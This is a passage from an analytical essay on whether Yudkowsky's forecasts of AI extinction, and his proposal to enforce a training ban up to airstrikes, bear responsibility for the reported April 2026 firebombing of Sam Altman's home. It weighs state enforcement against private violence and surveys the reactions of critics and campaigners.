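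His other reason is better. He thinks that if humanity survives, it will be partly because people talked openly about the danger, even though some listeners may do unhelpful things "after being driven mad by overhearing sane conversations". People can't organise against a threat they aren't allowed to describe. Silence would also have achieved little by April 2022, since MIRI had published conversations with the same gloomy outlook months before. And a forecast of extinction gives a violent person a motive but, unlike a weapon design, no new means. Someone who reaches the forecast alone gets that motive without any of Yudkowsky's arguments for restraint.

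As his one precaution, Yudkowsky ended the post with a joke about April Fools' Day, to leave people who might panic "an easy line of retreat". Readers could choose to believe the whole essay was a joke, and he expected some of them to be happier and less disruptive if they did. But readers who believe the forecast and find it unbearable are unlikely to dismiss it as a joke, and they are the ones most at risk of desperation.

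The curse applies to silence as well, so it doesn't show that Yudkowsky should have kept quiet. If everyone who sees a danger waits for the others to agree before mentioning it, nobody hears the warning. But the curse does give him a strong reason to care about the few readers who will take the message worst, and about how much of it they will see. One commenter suspected that most people who followed a link to the essay would read only its title or opening summary. The two-sentence summary contains the forecast and the phrase about dying with dignity, while the warnings against desperate schemes come much further down.

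## State enforcement, private violence and responsibility for doom rhetoric

In March 2023, a year after the essay, Yudkowsky repeated its forecast to a much larger audience in TIME magazine and added a call for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big clusters of specialised chips, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war if preventing large training runs required it.

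The article came up at a White House press briefing, and some readers took the airstrike sentence as a disguised call for anyone to attack AI companies. A defender of the proposal tried to prevent this reading in an online discussion among effective altruists, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. The defender thought a treaty backed by force might well be necessary, but said this didn't make it "open season" on terrible ideas that merely sound as extreme, and referred readers to the questions and answers in "Death with Dignity" for the reasons.

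A critic replied that the article went considerably further than a treaty. Enforcing a treaty normally means acting against countries that signed it and then broke it, whereas Yudkowsky proposed attacking countries whether or not they had signed. The critic was right about the wording. Defenders replied that a country that refused to join the Biological Weapons Convention and then openly built such weapons could also expect retaliation from the members, perhaps including military force. They added that if the great powers agreed on a ban, smaller countries would probably give way to diplomacy or sanctions long before any military strike.

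Other commenters argued about the odds. One thought the plan made sense for somebody who was 99% sure of doom but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the risk below 20%, as the commenter believed most AI experts do. Another answered that even a 15% risk of extinction should frighten people far more than nuclear war does. Neither weighed the benefit of a ban against the risk of enforcing it. Suppose a ban would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. Many people would accept the trade if enforcement added one percentage point to the risk of nuclear war, but few would if it added twenty. The case for airstrikes therefore depends on how much a ban would help and how a nuclear-armed target would react, as well as on Yudkowsky's forecast.

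### What separates a treaty from an attack

Yudkowsky set out the difference between state enforcement and private violence most fully in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026). State enforcement is force that governments use under a law or treaty. In a well-run country, he explains, it comes from a short list of sources whose rules people can learn, so anyone who pays their taxes knows that nobody will shoot them over taxes. Private violence can come from anybody, under rules the victim has no way of knowing. Most people would much rather live under force they can predict and avoid, though he grants that a bullet makes the same hole whoever fires it and that laws can be unjust.

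Yudkowsky also argues that only universal force could work. A superhuman AI in Iceland could kill people everywhere, so a ban that left out Iceland would protect nobody. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Google would appoint somebody else. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy its share of the chips. A campaigner who stops one coal-fired power station keeps some carbon out of the air, but he thinks that stopping 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly.

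A state that hasn't signed is the hardest case for Yudkowsky's distinction, and his example is North Korea. Suppose it steals chips and builds a data centre that nobody else can inspect. He says the United States and China should tell North Korea plainly that they are terrified and will destroy the building with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He would carry out the threat even though North Korea might respond with nuclear weapons, which he thinks is unlikely.

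This threat is predictable because it is meant to be announced in advance. Yudkowsky says this is why he wrote so bluntly in TIME, since wars have started when one side misread the other's warning. He mentions the view that Hitler mistook Britain's polite messages about Poland for weakness. The government in Pyongyang can also avoid the strike, though the technicians on the night shift may have no choice about being there.

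It is less clear who has licensed the force. A national law binds people who voted against it because there is an accepted procedure for passing laws, but no treaty procedure binds a country that stays out. One of the 2023 commenters asked whether, if only NATO adopted the ban, its threats to China would differ from a mafia's threatening letters. And if China then joined, would the members gain authority over Russia? The United Nations offers a partial answer. Its Security Council can authorise force against member states such as North Korea, but not against its five permanent members, which would veto it. A strike on North Korea with the Council's approval would be state enforcement in the full sense, while a NATO strike on a data centre in China would be an act of war even if the treaty allowed it.

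So the article proposed something that was harsher and had a weaker legal basis than enforcing a contract between its signatories. That is a good reason to object to the policy, but it doesn't make the policy more like private violence. Somebody who attacks an executive's home has announced no rule that the victim could have obeyed, is accountable to nobody, and leaves every other company running.

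A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* objected that predictable force and state force differ. States can be capricious, and people outside the government sometimes defend established rules against it, as Parliament claimed to do when it fought Charles I. This is a fair correction to Yudkowsky's account, but an army raised by a parliament is a poor precedent for violence by an individual with a grievance. Another reader asked what people should do if the law refuses to act because the industry has bought the politicians. The reply was that governments treat AI as a military priority, so a violent campaign would have to defeat the American and Chinese armed forces, which is harder than winning a vote.

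### The attacks of April 2026

Yudkowsky published that explanation three days after somebody firebombed the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The attack, at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, set an outside gate on fire but injured nobody. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of carrying out the attack and then going to OpenAI's headquarters and threatening to burn the building down. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that, according to the federal complaint, he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction", threatened Altman and contained a statement that anyone who advocates killing must "lead by example".

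San Francisco's district attorney charged him with attempted murder, attempted arson and other offences, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026), and he also faces federal charges. He has pleaded not guilty. In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. No court had yet ruled on whether he did it or on his state of mind.

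Two other shootings from the same period have no known connection with fear of extinction. Somebody fired a gun at Altman's home within three days of the firebombing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, reports that the authorities attributed the firebombing to hatred of AI but did not attribute the shooting to it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions shots fired at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. People oppose data centres for many local reasons, such as the price of electricity, so that incident is weak evidence about doom rhetoric (public statements that AI will probably or almost certainly kill everyone).

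The evidence about Moreno-Gama is better, because journalists from Longview Investigations had interviewed him in January for a podcast about AI. He told them that the arguments of Yudkowsky and two other prominent campaigners, Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy, "really got me into it". He had noticed that their opponents often had no good answers. Garry's List, a partisan site hostile to these campaigners, adds that he recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, four months before the attack.

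He said that Yudkowsky's arguments helped convince him that AI threatened everyone. Neither Longview's description of the interview nor reporters' descriptions of the complaint mention "Death with Dignity", and nothing else connects him with that essay. These sources also don't show him claiming that Yudkowsky approved of violence. His lawyer's account differs from the interviewer's, but the interviewer's impression of him as "earnest" and "cogent" in January doesn't rule out psychosis in April.

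Asked whether somebody should kill Altman, Moreno-Gama paused and said no, because one person wouldn't make "that much of a dent". This is nearly the argument against violence that Yudkowsky published in April, that AI would go on without any particular executive. If the prosecutors are right, Moreno-Gama attacked even though he already accepted that argument. Law enforcement officials say the document shows that he hoped to inspire others to follow him, and someone with that hope doesn't need to believe that one attack will stop AI.

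Commenters on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* saw a similar gap. Yudkowsky had compared attacking people to save the world with killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which doesn't work however desperate the parent is. One commenter agreed with the conclusion but thought no potential attacker would recognise themselves in the comparison, since puppies don't cause cancer but Altman does help drive the race to build AI. Another suggested that an attacker might hope to frighten other executives into stopping.

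Yudkowsky's best argument against someone who thinks like that is that violence turns the public and politicians against a cause. He says nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially in countries with working police forces. A commenter who had reviewed the research on protests held a similar but more cautious view, giving a 90% chance that peaceful protests work, 80% that violent ones don't, and only 40% that violent ones backfire. Others distrusted the research, suspecting that journals are reluctant to publish evidence that violence works and that violent movements sanitize their own history after they win.

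### What the campaigners said

Yudkowsky condemned the attack and wrote that Altman should not have to fear violence beyond the predictable force of the law, "nor fire in the night". He wanted the law to apply equally to Altman and everyone else, under a treaty like the one MIRI has drafted. MIRI's draft would gather the most powerful chips into a limited number of internationally supervised data centres.

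Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that PauseAI and Stop AI, the two activist groups journalists asked about the suspect, both condemned the violence and said he had never been a member. He had posted on both groups' servers on Discord, a messaging platform. Longview's reporters found that he had asked on Stop AI's server whether the group would ban him for talking about violence. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he posted 34 messages on its server over about two years. PauseAI found no explicit call for violence among them, though it had flagged one as ambiguous. Garry's List presents a closer connection, saying he held six "community roles" within PauseAI. But a Discord role can be just a label on a user's account, so this doesn't show that he did any work for the group.

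The groups rejected violence on moral grounds. PauseAI called violence against anyone "antithetical to everything we stand for", and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called the attack "utterly indefensible". Neither statement depends on whether violence would work. Yudkowsky mentions that people who fear extinction may have morals, but he rests his case on the claim that violence "would not work", because he expects that to persuade readers whom a moral appeal would not. This may be a good tactic with a sceptical audience. But unlike the moral statements, his argument leaves an opening for readers who think they have found an exception, as did his argument in 2022.

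### Who is responsible

In the 2023 discussion of the TIME article, one commenter predicted that Yudkowsky's message would lead to terrorist acts against chip clusters or people who work on AI. After the firebombing, much more powerful people linked such rhetoric to violence, and NonZero Newsletter collected several of their reactions. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that the ideas of the "Doomers" "do have consequences" once they put them out there. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, pointed to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, read some of the suspect's posts and concluded that rhetoric about existential risk had shaped "a long radicalization process". Garry's List went furthest, calling the attacks the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology.

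These critics have a serious argument. Campaigners tell people that everyone they love is about to die, that named companies are responsible, and that the political system is failing to stop those companies, then ask them to write to their representatives. Many listeners will feel that the request doesn't match the emergency, and a few may decide that the speaker wants more extreme action but won't say so. Many people will also know the book only by its title, as with the 2022 essay.

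Yudkowsky replies that a belief isn't false just because somebody could use it to justify violence. He is right, but this only answers critics who treat the risk of violence as a reason to reject his forecast. Lehane's remark was about what happens when people hear the forecast, and that could be harmful even if the forecast is true.

Yudkowsky accepts that the leaders of a movement must ask their followers to behave, and says they do ask. He says nobody can expect them to succeed every time, because some people in any large population are mentally ill. If leaders were held to that standard, he argues, "the whim of any madman" would decide what everybody else may discuss. He also rejects the charge of "stochastic terrorism", which means speech that makes violence by some unknown person more likely without asking for it. He argues that if the term covered every harsh criticism that might provoke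 somebody to violence, it would also cover criticism of oil companies and abortion clinics.

American law protects Yudkowsky's essay. Since 1969, the Supreme Court has treated speech as punishable incitement only if the speaker intends it to produce imminent lawless action and it is likely to do so. An essay that tells readers not to attack anyone falls far short of that standard. Moral responsibility is broader, though, because people can be careless about effects they don't intend. How careless Yudkowsky has been depends partly on whether his forecast is right. If it is, silence could lead to billions of deaths, and the warning justifies a small added risk of an attack. If AI poses little danger, he has frightened vulnerable people for nothing. Observers who disagree about AI will therefore tend to disagree about his responsibility, even if they agree on every fact about the suspect.

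The aftermath of the firebombing gives some support to the claim that violence sets back the cause. Altman called for people to "de-escalate the rhetoric", and within days opponents of AI regulation were using the attack to discredit campaigners who had condemned it. The old argument about the TIME article also resumed, and Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI doom, was soon arguing with a guest over what its sentence about a rogue data centre had meant. None of this measures public opinion, but there is little sign that the attack helped the people who fear extinction.

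Yudkowsky also accuses some supporters of faster AI development of goading his side into violence. They ask why people who truly expect extinction haven't attacked anyone. He tells young readers that nobody taunts an enemy into doing something that would help that enemy, and concludes that the taunts prove violence would hurt the cause. They don't prove this, because someone who asks the question may just want to show that the believers are insincere. Still, these critics repeat the inference from doom to violence that they blame Yudkowsky for encouraging, and they omit his warnings against it.

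AI companies have used doom rhetoric too. Platformer notes that Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and that he used some of the same language in his blog post calling for calm. Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues that less apocalyptic language would help prevent further violence and that the debate must rest on "facts and not fear".

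Some researchers also blame the optimists. In July 2026, Combs reported in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* that the extremism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage and others see a danger in talk of AI as inevitable, since it can make people desperate. This is close to the complaint about "Death with Dignity", although the message comes from people who think AI will be wonderful. A worker who hears that AI will certainly take their job and that no law or vote can prevent it also has reason to feel that ordinary politics is pointless. If desperation comes from believing that nothing can be done, a company that says nobody can stop AI may contribute to it as much as a campaigner who says AI will kill everyone.

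Accusations of extremism can themselves do harm. Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026) argues that US intelligence documents exaggerate the threat of "anti-tech violent extremist activity" against data centres, and that the label helps silence people who protest against the centres. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes anti-technology violence seriously but says that groups like PauseAI and Stop AI reflect "genuine public concern, not extremism". Officials who treat such groups as a step towards terrorism may discourage the lawful campaigning that Yudkowsky offers frightened people as the alternative to violence.
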